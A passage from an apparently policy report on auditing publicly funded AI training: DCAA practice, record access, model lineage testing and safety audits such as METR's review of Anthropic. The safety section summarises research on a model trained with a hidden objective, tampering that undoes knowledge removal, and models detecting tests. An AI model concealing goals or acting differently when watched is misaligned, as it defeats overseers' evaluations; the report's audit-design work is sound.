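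Audits probably also change what companies claim in the first place. DCAA reported that companies withdrew $4.2 billion from 1,229 submissions in fiscal 2024, compared with $760 million in exceptions from that year's incurred-cost work. Some of the withdrawals are evidence of deterrence, which is how DCAA presents the total, but others were costs that companies dropped only after an auditor questioned them.

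### Resident offices and business-system audits

DCAA keeps permanent staff at the sites of its largest contractors. In fiscal 2024, about 130 of its 220 offices shared premises with a contractor. Four divisions, with about 300 employees each, dealt with only six companies in total: Boeing, Lockheed Martin, BAE, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX. DCAA has since merged those divisions into directorates for air, land and sea, and by fiscal 2025 it had just under 200 offices.

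A resident auditor already knows the company's systems and the people who run them, and can check work while it is going on, when memories are fresher and records have had less time to change. In a floor check, for example, auditors visit a workplace, ask employees what they are doing and compare the answers with the employees' timesheets. But auditors who spend years inside one company may start to see things its way, which is a good reason to rotate them.

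DCAA also audits business systems, the procedures that produce a contractor's figures. An adequate accounting system keeps each contract's costs separate, leaves out expenses the government won't pay for, and records employees' hours as they work them. If the system is sound, the auditor can test fewer individual charges. Audits in the category that includes business system audits took an average of 291 days in fiscal 2024.

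The defense rules let a contracting officer who finds a serious weakness in a contractor's business system withhold 5 percent of certain payments, or up to 10 percent if several systems are weak, until the contractor fixes the problem. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026) replaced the department's text on contract administration and audit services in March, so an auditor should check the percentages in the contract itself.

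### When a contractor refuses access

DCAA treats a long, unexplained delay in providing records much like a refusal. The auditor first finds out who at the company decided to withhold the records and why, since a manager may release what a junior employee would not. If the company still withholds them, the auditor writes to a senior official there, identifies the records, explains why they are needed for the audit and sets a deadline. After that, DCAA's managers take the matter to the contracting officer and, if necessary, to their own headquarters.

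When a contractor hasn't produced records, the risk of losing payment usually matters more than written requests. A contractor has to support the costs it claims, so the auditor can question any cost that lacks records, and the contracting officer can suspend or disallow payment. The company then has to produce the records to be paid.

As a last step, DCAA's director can use 10 USC 3841 to subpoena records that the Defense Department already has a right to audit, and the government can ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. DCAA has rarely used this power. The department's inspector general has broader subpoena power, and a company that refuses DCAA may receive a subpoena from the inspector general instead.

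Litigation can hold up an audit for years. According to DCAA, one contractor's cost submissions from as far back as 2012 were still waiting in fiscal 2024 because of a court dispute. Such a delay would be a much bigger problem for an AI auditor, because the developer would have replaced the model several times by the end of the case.

### Four court decisions on the limits

In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "directly pertinent". Merck had sold drugs to the government under fixed-price contracts, and the Comptroller General asked for records of almost all its costs, including research, marketing, distribution and administration. The government argued that these records were pertinent because the price of a drug must cover all of a company's expenses. The Court allowed access to records of the direct costs of making the drugs, such as materials, labour and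 factory overhead. It refused access to the other categories unless Merck had allocated those costs to the contracts. The Court reasoned that the government's reading would open nearly every business record to inspection, and that Congress had added the word "directly" to keep officials from prying into a contractor's affairs.

The same wording in an AI award would probably cover the logs of the funded training run. It might not cover the developer's earlier research or the marketing of the finished model, even though both affected what the public got for its money. A drafter who wants those records should name them, or at least leave out "directly", as Alternate I does.

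In *United States v. Westinghouse* (3d Cir. 1986), Westinghouse refused to give DCAA the reports its internal auditors had written for management, and the Defense Department's inspector general subpoenaed them. Westinghouse objected that the inspector general was just lending DCAA a power that DCAA lacked. The appeals court enforced the subpoena because the inspector general had independently decided to issue it and was using it to look for fraud and waste, which is part of that office's job. An inspector general can therefore help another agency's auditors, but must have a proper purpose of its own.

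DCAA had its own subpoena power by the time of the first *Newport News Shipbuilding* case (4th Cir. 1988), in which it tried and failed to enforce a subpoena for a Navy shipbuilder's internal audit reports. The court held that DCAA could subpoena only the kind of records it had a right to audit, which were those bearing on the costs and prices of government contracts. The internal audits contained the staff's subjective assessments of how the company was run. Congress had given the inspector general the wider task of looking for waste and mismanagement, and the court saw no sign that Congress meant DCAA to have the same reach.

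DCAA won the second *Newport News* case later that year. This time it had asked for the company's federal tax returns, financial statements and supporting schedules. The company argued that the subpoena power didn't cover general corporate records like these. The court disagreed, because the documents held objective financial information that DCAA could use to check the costs the company had charged the government. A document could be useful for this even if the company hadn't relied on it to set its prices.

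These two decisions are the most important of the four for AI. A training log or cloud invoice is an objective record, like a tax return. A developer's internal memo on whether a model is safe enough to release looks more like an internal audit, and an auditor with only a general right to cost records might never see it. But the Fourth Circuit was interpreting DCAA's statute and did not limit what a company can agree to, so an award that expressly lists internal safety evaluations should avoid the problem.

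Congress returned to internal audits in section 832 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013. It told DCAA to document each request for a company's internal audit report, including why the auditor needs it, how the company responded and any reason for refusing. DCAA may use the reports only to evaluate the company's internal controls and the reliability of its business systems. Congress did not clearly require companies to hand them over, so the first *Newport News* decision still matters. The restriction on use is worth copying, because a developer may be more willing to show a frank safety review if the auditor can't use the review to reopen every cost.

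### DCAA's results and how it counts savings

In fiscal 2025, DCAA had $707.9 million in funding and 3,778 authorised staff, about 89 percent of them auditors. It examined $788.4 billion, issued 2,480 audit reports and 7,047 memos, and reported $5.3 billion in savings. It did this after some employees agreed to leave under the government's deferred resignation programme. DCAA also hires private accountants for some incurred-cost audits. GAO, the audit agency headed by the Comptroller General, found that this let DCAA's own staff spend more time on riskier work.

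The $788.4 billion can include some projects more than once, because DCAA may audit a proposal and later audit the costs of the same work. The total is not the same as a year's defense spending.

DCAA calculates the savings itself. It waits until a contracting officer has acted on an audit or memo, then records the reduction as a net saving. Most of a year's savings therefore come from audits of earlier years. This method is stricter than counting everything the auditors question. Those questioned amounts, called exceptions, came to $18.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Reynolds, or about three and a half times the savings.

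But part of the savings figure is an estimate. When an audit leads a contractor to fix its accounting system, no contracting officer reduces a specific bill, so DCAA estimates what the improvement is worth. The apparent increase in fiscal 2024 came from a new way of counting that included $1.7 billion of these estimates in the reported total of $5.1 billion. Without them, the total would have been $3.4 billion, within the range of $3.0 billion to $3.7 billion for the previous four years.

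Reynolds noted that audits of proposed prices saved $16.20 for each dollar they cost in fiscal 2025, compared with $1.80 for audits of costs already incurred. The government can change a price before it signs a contract more easily than it can recover money afterwards.

### Which habits carry over to AI developers

DCAA's method of tracing a claim back to its evidence should work well for compute use. An auditor could match the hours in the developer's final report to the computing centre's logs, then trace a sample of jobs to the code and dataset each one used and the checkpoint it produced. DCAA's practice of selecting audits by risk should also work. A public body with 300 awards could examine the largest recipients, those with poor records, and a random few of the others so that no recipient can count on avoiding an audit.

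The business-system audit may be the best idea to borrow. If the award required the developer to label every training job with the project it served, an auditor could test the labelling early and look at fewer jobs later. The auditor could also adapt the floor check by picking a job that is running and asking the engineer responsible what it is for. Someone should also physically count any hardware the public has paid for. When DCAA checked government property held by contractors at 93 locations, it found that the records were only 70 percent accurate.

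The separation between auditor and decision-maker is also worth keeping. The developer can respond to a draft finding, and an official who didn't write it decides what to do about it. That official should have to record the reasons for rejecting a finding. Otherwise, a low rate of upheld findings will be as hard to interpret as DCAA's.

DCAA's financial leverage carries over less well. The agency can question a bill that the government hasn't finally settled, but a recipient of free computing time may have no bill outstanding once training ends. The public body would need other leverage, such as an agreed price for misused hours or the power to refuse the recipient further awards. Resident offices also make little sense for a company with one award, but they might suit a developer that trains on a national laboratory's machine every year.

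DCAA's auditors work from detailed cost rules built up over decades, so two auditors looking at the same lunch bill should reach the same answer. The largest gap is that they have no comparable rules for deciding whether a developer tested a model adequately for dangerous abilities.

Other defense bodies come closer to that kind of judgment. The Defense Contract Management Agency sends quality specialists into factories to check products and processes against the contract's technical requirements, and the government can reject what fails. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency uses a published security rule to review how companies protect classified information, and a company that does badly can lose the clearance it needs for classified work. That penalty doesn't depend on withholding payment, so it would suit a developer that has already used up its computing time.

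## Access to training records, deployments and downstream uses

Auditors at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) can ask for a general ledger because every contractor keeps one. AI developers keep no equivalent record of a model's history, which is usually spread over job logs, settings files, storage systems and chat messages. They may delete much of it within months to save space. If an audit clause covers only "records", the recipient has a lot of discretion over what the auditor sees, so the drafter should list the specific evidence it covers.

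### Training records

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job scheduler logs | Computing centre or cloud company | Which account used which processors, and when | The recipient chooses the job names |
| Run configurations, the settings files for each job | Recipient | Model size, datasets, starting weights | Someone can edit the file after the run |
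| Data inventories | Recipient | What data the recipient held, and under which licences | A listed dataset may never have gone into the model |
| Checkpoints | Recipient, sometimes the centre | What a run had produced at a given moment | The recipient may have kept only the convenient ones |
| Evaluation results | Recipient, outside testers | How well a checkpoint performed | The recipient may report the best of many attempts |
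| Records of failed runs | Recipient; the centre has error codes | Where unproductive hours went | "Failed" can be a label for diverted work |

The scheduler log is usually the most reliable of these because the recipient doesn't write it. The other records are more useful if the recipient copies the scheduler's job number into each configuration and checkpoint. An auditor at the hospital translation company could then pick a job from the centre's log, read its configuration and load the checkpoint it produced. If the training data was mostly source code and the checkpoint writes software better than it translates, the job probably belonged to the coding assistant. The data alone wouldn't be enough to show this, since developers of translation models may include some code too.

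The clause should cover failed runs, which are easy to leave out. Large training jobs crash, and developers abandon many small experiments, so even an honest recipient will have many wasted hours. But if the clause covers only the finished model, the company could attribute its missing 150,000 hours to failures without providing any evidence. A real crash normally leaves an error message and a partial checkpoint, and is often followed soon afterwards by a restart.

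The Department of Energy's sample data use agreement for Genesis projects has wording that a drafter could borrow. It requires the national laboratory and its partner to keep training and evaluation logs, data lineage, and model versions with their settings and random seeds. These records must be "sufficient to reproduce results and support safety audits". An optional attachment lists each AI artifact with its owner and licence. However, the clause sets no retention period, and the laboratory and its partner owe the duty to each other. The same wording should also be in the award itself, because the department's auditor would otherwise be relying on a contract between other parties.

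### Deployments

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model registry, the developer's internal catalogue | Recipient | Which versions exist and which model each came from | The entry for a model's parent may be blank or wrong |
| Release decisions | Recipient's managers | Who approved which use, and when | Staff may have started using the model earlier |
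| Serving records | Recipient or cloud host | Which version ran behind a product on a given day | One product name can cover several models |
| Internal-use records | Recipient | Which staff and systems rely on the model | Informal use may leave few traces |
| Customer lists | Recipient, resellers | Who bought access | A reseller with a thousand clients may appear as one customer |

An auditor learns more by asking which model version a product used on each of several past dates than by asking only which one it uses now, because the version may have changed. To check the current version, the auditor can send the same test questions to the public service and to a copy loaded from the registry. Small differences are normal because developers compress models and add filters, but the developer should explain large ones.

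The award terms should define deployment to include internal use. A developer could keep the funded model off the market but use it to generate training data for a commercial model, and that use would not appear on the customer list.

Customer records matter even more if the award limits who may receive the model. The sample data use agreement includes a "U.S. first" restriction that lasts two years after the main agreement ends. During that time, the recipient needs the department's approval to give foreign-owned or foreign-controlled organisations access to non-public project data, which includes unreleased weights. An auditor checking this needs to know who owns each customer as well as its address. The restriction exempts free licences to the general public, so a recipient could publish its weights without approval but would need approval to license them privately to a British hospital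 company. It is less clear whether selling a hosted model's answers counts as giving access to the data behind it.

### Downstream uses

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence terms and contracts | Recipient, customers | Which uses the developer permits | Customers may ignore them |
| Misuse reports | Recipient, hosting sites, police | Known cases and the response | A rise may reflect better detection |
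| Aggregated usage statistics | Recipient or cloud host | Broad types and volumes of use | The developer chooses the categories, and automatic labelling makes mistakes |
| Public model pages and download counts | Model-sharing sites | Derivatives whose makers name the parent | One download may serve nobody or a million people |

Usage statistics are a reasonable compromise because the auditor doesn't have to read users' conversations, which would raise serious privacy problems. The parties should agree on the categories in advance, because if the hospital company chooses its own, "language tasks" could cover both discharge letters and advertising copy. The auditor should also see how the company assigns uses to categories, and how much traffic it leaves out because customers have switched off logging.

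Openly released weights are nearly impossible to track, because a copy on a private machine sends no data back to the developer. Maestrale was easy to find only because its makers named Mistral 7B as its base model.

A sensible clause therefore lets the auditor examine the decision to release, specifically which licence the recipient chose, what it checked beforehand, and whether it published the promised documentation. The recipient can report derivatives it learns about, but should not have to promise to find them all. The sample data use agreement also requires open-source releases to acknowledge the department's support. If later developers keep that acknowledgement, the auditor can search for its wording to find derivatives.

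### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the hospital company launches a new product and says the product does not derive from the funded model, the auditor can first check the registry and run configurations. If those records are missing or doubtful, the auditor can compare the models themselves.

The best evidence that two models are related comes from their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started training from separately chosen random weights. The test assumes that they did, generates artificial copies of the models that would be equally likely under that assumption, and checks whether the real pair is more alike than the copies are. The result is a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. The test correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight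 models. It still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

A perfect score on 21 models is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the error rate when a developer is trying to hide something. The same researchers built another test for that situation, which matches the internal activity of two models. It withstands deliberate disguise and changes in architecture, and can identify which components the models share, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

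Even exact p-values allow some false alarms. If a public body tested 300 unrelated products and flagged every p-value below 0.01, it should expect about three false matches. A match is a good reason to demand the training records, but it shouldn't be treated as a finding by itself.

Common ancestry is a bigger problem in practice. If the company started both its funded run and its new product from Mistral 7B, the test would correctly show that the two models are related, although neither descends from the other. The auditor would need the weights from the start and end of the funded run to see whether the product shares the changes made during it. But the test can miss distillation. A student model that starts from random weights would appear independent even if it learned mostly from the funded model's outputs, so the auditor has to look for those outputs in the student's training data.

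Researchers often assume, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) does, that the tester has full access to the original model but can only query the model suspected of being derived from it. An auditor with a good access right can examine both, but may still be limited to querying the suspect model when a third party runs it.

Black-box results are less precise. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared output patterns across 32 models with documented relationships. For each model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, the method narrowed the search to a small group of relatives but had trouble telling the exact parent from close alternatives. *Stemma* (2026) warns that existing fingerprints can shift when someone changes the prompts, the deployment or the model. Its own method reduces a model's outputs to a limited set of decisions and checks whether the suspect model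 has inherited the pattern. This method separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier ones did.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model was derived from another model, which gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights. Language models tend to remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones, so the test looks for a link between the suspect model's behaviour and the order of the original model's training data. It can also work from text the suspect model has produced. Because the test needs a record of the training order, drafters of funding terms have a practical reason to require recipients to keep one.

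### When public compute paid for only part of a model

Suppose a hospital company used a million publicly funded computing hours to train a translation model, then spent nine million of its own hours on further training and sold the result to insurers. The public would have paid for a tenth of the computing. The company would argue that the insurance product is private work, and could cite the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the audit right in *Bowsher v. Merck*. The agency would answer that the product still contains the model the public paid to train. An audit right over "pertinent" records could plausibly support either side.

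The agency's case for access depends on which stage of development it funded. The case is strongest for initial training, because later versions build directly on those weights. If the public paid to fine-tune a model the company already owned, the finished product is still relevant, but the auditor has a weak claim to the records of the original private training. If the company used public compute to produce training data for another model, that model may share no weights with the one that produced the data, though it could still benefit greatly. If the company used the compute for experiments that showed which settings to avoid, nearly everything it builds later might benefit, so an audit right based on that benefit would have no practical limit.

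One solution is to limit audit rights to products for which the public paid for more than, say, 20 percent of the computing. A company could easily avoid this rule by training for longer on its own machines, which would lower the public share. Calculating that share would also require comparing hours on different chips.

Patent law offers a better approach. Under the standard federal patent clause, 37 CFR 401.14, an invention is covered if the recipient conceived it or first made it work during the funded research, however much private money the recipient spends afterwards. An award could similarly cover any model that starts from funded weights or is deliberately trained on a funded model's outputs. The word "deliberately" is needed because text from many models is now on the open web, and a developer can pick some up by accident.

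### How wide the right should be

A narrow audit right covers only the funded training run. It costs little to exercise, is hard to dispute and is unlikely to deter applicants. But if the developer trains the model further, even for a day, the right does not cover the deployed version. This scope suits an award under which the recipient's only substantive promise is about how it will use the computing hours.

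A middle scope for audit rights covers the funded model and its derivatives. It lets auditors track what the public paid for through deployment as well as training. But the recipient draws up the list of derivatives, so an auditor who may look only at listed models can't tell whether the list is complete. New derivatives could also keep appearing for many years.

Company-wide access would solve the problem of incomplete records and make it easier to spot publicly funded compute hours diverted to an unrelated project. But it is disproportionate for a modest award because it would expose research the public never supported. A developer with other sources of compute would probably refuse it.

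Developers may also fear that officials will use a broad audit right selectively. In August 2025, the US Commerce Secretary ordered a review of Harvard's federally funded patents and threatened to take ownership of them, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. The government was in a much wider dispute with the university at the time. Whether or not that review was justified, a company could reasonably ask for written grounds before an audit that reaches beyond the funded work.

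The middle scope is the best default, with one limited check on the recipient's other models. The auditor should be able to see an index of all the recipient's models, showing only their names, dates and parent models, and choose a few not listed as derivatives for lineage testing on the recipient's own systems. This would make hiding a derivative risky without opening every project to inspection.

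### What invention reports show about tracking later use

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money. In return, agencies may require periodic reports on how the owner "or his licensees or assignees" are using an invention, according to NIST's *Utilization Reports*. The standard patent clause, which the Genesis sample includes, lets the agency ask once a year about the state of development, the first commercial sale, royalties and other reasonable matters. The agency may not share the answers outside government without permission.

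Recipients have therefore long accepted a duty to report on what other companies do with publicly funded work. The clause applies to patentable inventions, which might include a new training method. It probably doesn't cover a model's weights, because developers usually protect software through copyright or secrecy. An AI award needs its own reporting clause, but recipients would already be familiar with the idea.

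The compliance record is mixed and hard to interpret. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1999) examined 2,083 patents from 1997 that appeared to involve federal money. Only 6.1 percent were in both official records of the government's rights, and agencies couldn't resolve 70 percent of the cases GAO sent them. Poor record-keeping explained much of this. When GAO took 348 cases to the recipients, they had proof of filing for 93 and said they had filed under an earlier application for another 161. GAO also found 11 inventions that nobody had reported.

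GAO's *Federal Research* (2015) describes two ways the Energy Department tried to find unreported inventions. Its lawyers reviewed 99 completed awards and found three suspected cases, one of which was a data-entry error. They also searched for patents that acknowledged the department's funding but were missing from its database. Among 549 such patents, they identified 100 possible failures to report. Of the first 16 recipients to resolve their cases, 11 had failed to disclose properly, all in good faith, and five had complied.

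The patent search worked because inventors must acknowledge federal support in the patent. An AI award could require the recipient to include a similar acknowledgment in the model card (the public description of a model) for every derivative it releases. Auditors could then check the recipient's reports against its public releases.

GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) reports that some universities found reports on use the most time-consuming part of the system, and one hired a full-time employee for them. Another found it especially hard to get information when a licensee had sublicensed the invention. However, a group representing small businesses did not consider the reporting rules a major obstacle to selling products.

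The number of inventions that still go unreported is unknown. The government's reporting website has no question asking recipients to confirm that an award produced no inventions, so an empty record could mean either that there were none or that the recipient didn't report them. Officials told GAO that they couldn't easily add the question because the site has no list of every award. A compute programme has such a list, so it should require an answer from each recipient, even if the answer is "none".

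The reporting form should be short. Energy Department officials said that recipients had licensed about 11 percent of the inventions in the reporting system and commercialised about 2 percent, and the department asks its extra questions only about those inventions. Section 401.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting on utilization of subject inventions*, also directs agencies to accept data in the recipient's usual format where feasible. But agency officials complained to GAO that free-form invention disclosures take longer to review. For models, a few fixed fields (name, parent, product, dates) with the company's own records attached would be a fair compromise.

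### How long the right should last

Three years after closeout, the usual period in American awards, can be long enough to audit a model's whole commercial life. If the hospital company started selling its model at closeout and retired it after eighteen months, as Mistral did with its 7B model, the auditor would have another eighteen months to inspect it. Later audits would also be harder, because old software becomes difficult to run and the engineers who remember the project leave.

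A fixed three-year access period would reward a recipient that waited. A company might launch its model two years late, or a hospital might build the model into equipment it keeps for a decade. Derivatives can remain on sale long after the original has been withdrawn.

Invention reports are a precedent for a reporting duty that continues after the funded work ends. The Energy Department requires recipients to file them every year for at least ten years after first disclosing the invention, under section 910.364 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting on utilization of subject inventions*. A recipient that fails to report could lose its rights in the invention, according to the Energy Department's *Invention Utilization Reports*, and the same penalty would suit an AI award.

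Ten years of full audit access would be harder to justify than ten years of short reports, so the audit right could instead last as long as the recipient uses or sells a covered model, plus one year, with a minimum of three years and a maximum of ten. Most of the evidence costs little to store. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes, so the first and last checkpoints together take about 28 gigabytes. A thousand intermediate checkpoints would take about 14 terabytes, and the recipient could reasonably delete most of them after three years.

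### Model wording

The following clauses use the middle scope. They assume that the award defines "auditor" and "awarded compute".

> A covered model is any model that the recipient trains wholly or partly with awarded compute, or that the recipient or an affiliate makes from a covered model by further training, merging or compression, or by deliberately using its outputs as training data. For all work that used awarded compute, including failed runs, the recipient must keep and show the auditor the job logs, configurations, random seeds, data inventories, data order, evaluation results, and starting and final weights. Each year the recipient must list its covered models, their parents, and the products and internal systems that use them, or state that there are none. The auditor may check the list against the recipient's model registry, release decisions, serving records and customer records.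 To check that the list is complete, the auditor may also see an index of all the recipient's models, showing only name, date and parent, and may test a reasonable sample on the recipient's systems for descent from a covered model. The recipient must give the auditor its licence terms, misuse reports and aggregated usage statistics for covered models, and must report any derivatives by others that it knows of, but it need not trace copies of openly released weights. These duties last until the later of three years after the final report and one year after the recipient stops using or offering its last covered model, but no longer than ten years after the final report. The recipient may delete intermediate checkpoints after three years.

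These terms would fit a user agreement or an "other transaction" agreement. In a federal grant, the ban on extra access requirements and longer record retention probably rules out the completeness and duration clauses, but the agency could still make the yearly deployment list a project deliverable.

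## Examining a developer's safety and security practices

After establishing which models came out of an award and where they run, an auditor examines whether the developer handles them safely. Unlike computing hours, safety has no unit of measurement that both sides accept, so the auditor depends heavily on what the parties wrote down beforehand.

### Finding a rule to audit against

Suppose the hospital translation company's award required the recipient to "take appropriate steps to prevent dangerous mistranslations". The auditor learns that two engineers spent an afternoon reading fifty translated discharge letters before the company released its model. A medical translator would probably call that far too few. But the company can answer that it thought fifty letters appropriate, and nothing in the award contradicts it. The auditor can describe the test and recommend a better one, but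 cannot report a finding of noncompliance.

A usable promise would look more like this:

> Before each release, two qualified medical translators will check 2,000 letters translated by the exact version that the recipient plans to release. The recipient will not release a version that changes a drug name or dose in more than two of those letters. It will keep the letters, the translations and the translators' notes for five years.

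If the notes cover only 1,400 letters, or the company tested a version three weeks older than the one it released, the auditor has a finding. Even if the company keeps its promise, two wrong doses in 2,000 letters may be too many. The auditor can't apply a stricter limit than the award sets, so the agency should ask doctors about the limit before it signs.

An award condition like this is the best criterion because the parties can fit it to the model. Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. An award can adopt a framework as its criterion if it attaches a dated copy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework, because outsiders often can't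 tell. The paper treats this as separate from judging whether the framework is good enough. It gives options, from minimal to comprehensive, for what evidence the reviewer sees, how much the public learns and other features of the review. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly embarrass the company.

A company with a weak framework could easily pass such a review, so someone has to judge the framework itself before the award is signed, while the agency can still ask for changes.

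State law can also supply a criterion. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The hospital company is far too small to be covered by these duties, and the law gives a funding agency no access to a developer's records. But an agency could write the same duties into an award for a recipient of any size and add a right to inspect the recipient's records.

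Technical standards work best for security. The US standards institute's SP 800-171 lists requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers, such as login controls and activity logs, and assessors already check defense suppliers against it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels according to how capable an attacker the developer could withstand. If an award names one of those levels, the auditor can check who has permission to copy the weights and who has copied them. With the developer's agreement, a specialist could also try to move a dummy file as large as the weights out of the developer's network to see whether anyone notices.

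### Which claims each kind of access can test

| Access | A claim it can test | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | "Our safety committee approved this release" | Whether staff waited for the approval |
| Interviews | "Any engineer can delay a launch over a safety concern" | Whether staff feel free to answer honestly |
| Black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) | "The public chatbot refuses to help with weapons" | Whether an untried prompt would get round the refusal |
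| White-box access (weights and internal workings) | "We removed the dangerous knowledge from the model" | Whether a better method would still find it |
| Internal data | "Every version we released scored below our danger threshold" | Whether the company kept and showed all the results |

These kinds of access are most useful together. Committee minutes might record that the hospital company approved a release on 3 March, while an engineer says in an interview that two hospitals were already using the model on 1 March. Serving records would show whether the hospitals were using the model before the approval.

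In 2024 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, which let them send prompts to a model and read its answers. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on this that year in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send prompts has to search an enormous range of possible inputs largely by trial and error. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, and can train the model a little further, which may bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. They also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results, because a model's answers alone don't reveal how the developer built or tested it.

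Later experiments have supported much of this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Since only one team failed, and it lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights mattered on their own. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. An auditor limited to prompts could easily have accepted a developer's claim that the knowledge was gone.

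How much this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can carry out the same further training, so the auditor should try it first. If it only sells access through its own service, black-box tests with the usual filters on are a fair guide to what an ordinary customer can do, but not to what an employee or someone who stole the weights could do.

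Developers have started to give evaluators more access. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Models now often detect when they are being tested, so an auditor needs records and interviews to support conclusions drawn from the models' behaviour.

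### Assurance levels

An auditor's report of no serious problem means something quite different if the auditor examined the raw data than if they read a summary the company wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
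| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer unchecked company statements, and a wider look at the company's risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An award clause that requires the auditor to certify that the recipient has concealed nothing would demand a level of assurance that, as the last two rows show, nobody can yet provide for a frontier developer. It would be better to name a level that auditors can reach and require the report to list which company statements they accepted without checking.

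Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. If the auditor tested version 3 of the hospital model and the company retrains it a week later, the report should no longer count as evidence about the current product. An award could require the recipient to report every significant retraining so that the agency can decide whether to repeat the test.

Their proposal covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. That is broader than an access right limited to the funded model and its derivatives, but a compromise is possible because much company-wide evidence also concerns the funded model. The auditor could examine the security of the system that stores the model's weights, and the minutes of the committee that approved its release, without seeing the company's plans for unrelated models.

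### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a detailed example of how much an auditor can learn from deep access. METR wanted to know how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of any speed-up came from AI. This is a safety question because a company whose AI helps build the next model may have less time to test each one. Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research, which METR could compare the evidence with.

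METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The internal data METR received included measures from different stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from its report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

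*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied entirely on internal data and interviews, and had to trust that Anthropic's scores were genuine.

#### The estimate

The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

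Based on this and evidence METR couldn't publish, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that messier work might not have sped up as much, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

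METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but this was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

The interviews helped explain the numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried many more. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. An auditor who relied on those polls would have badly overstated the company's progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run.

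#### The August risk report

Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR could compare it with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

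According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

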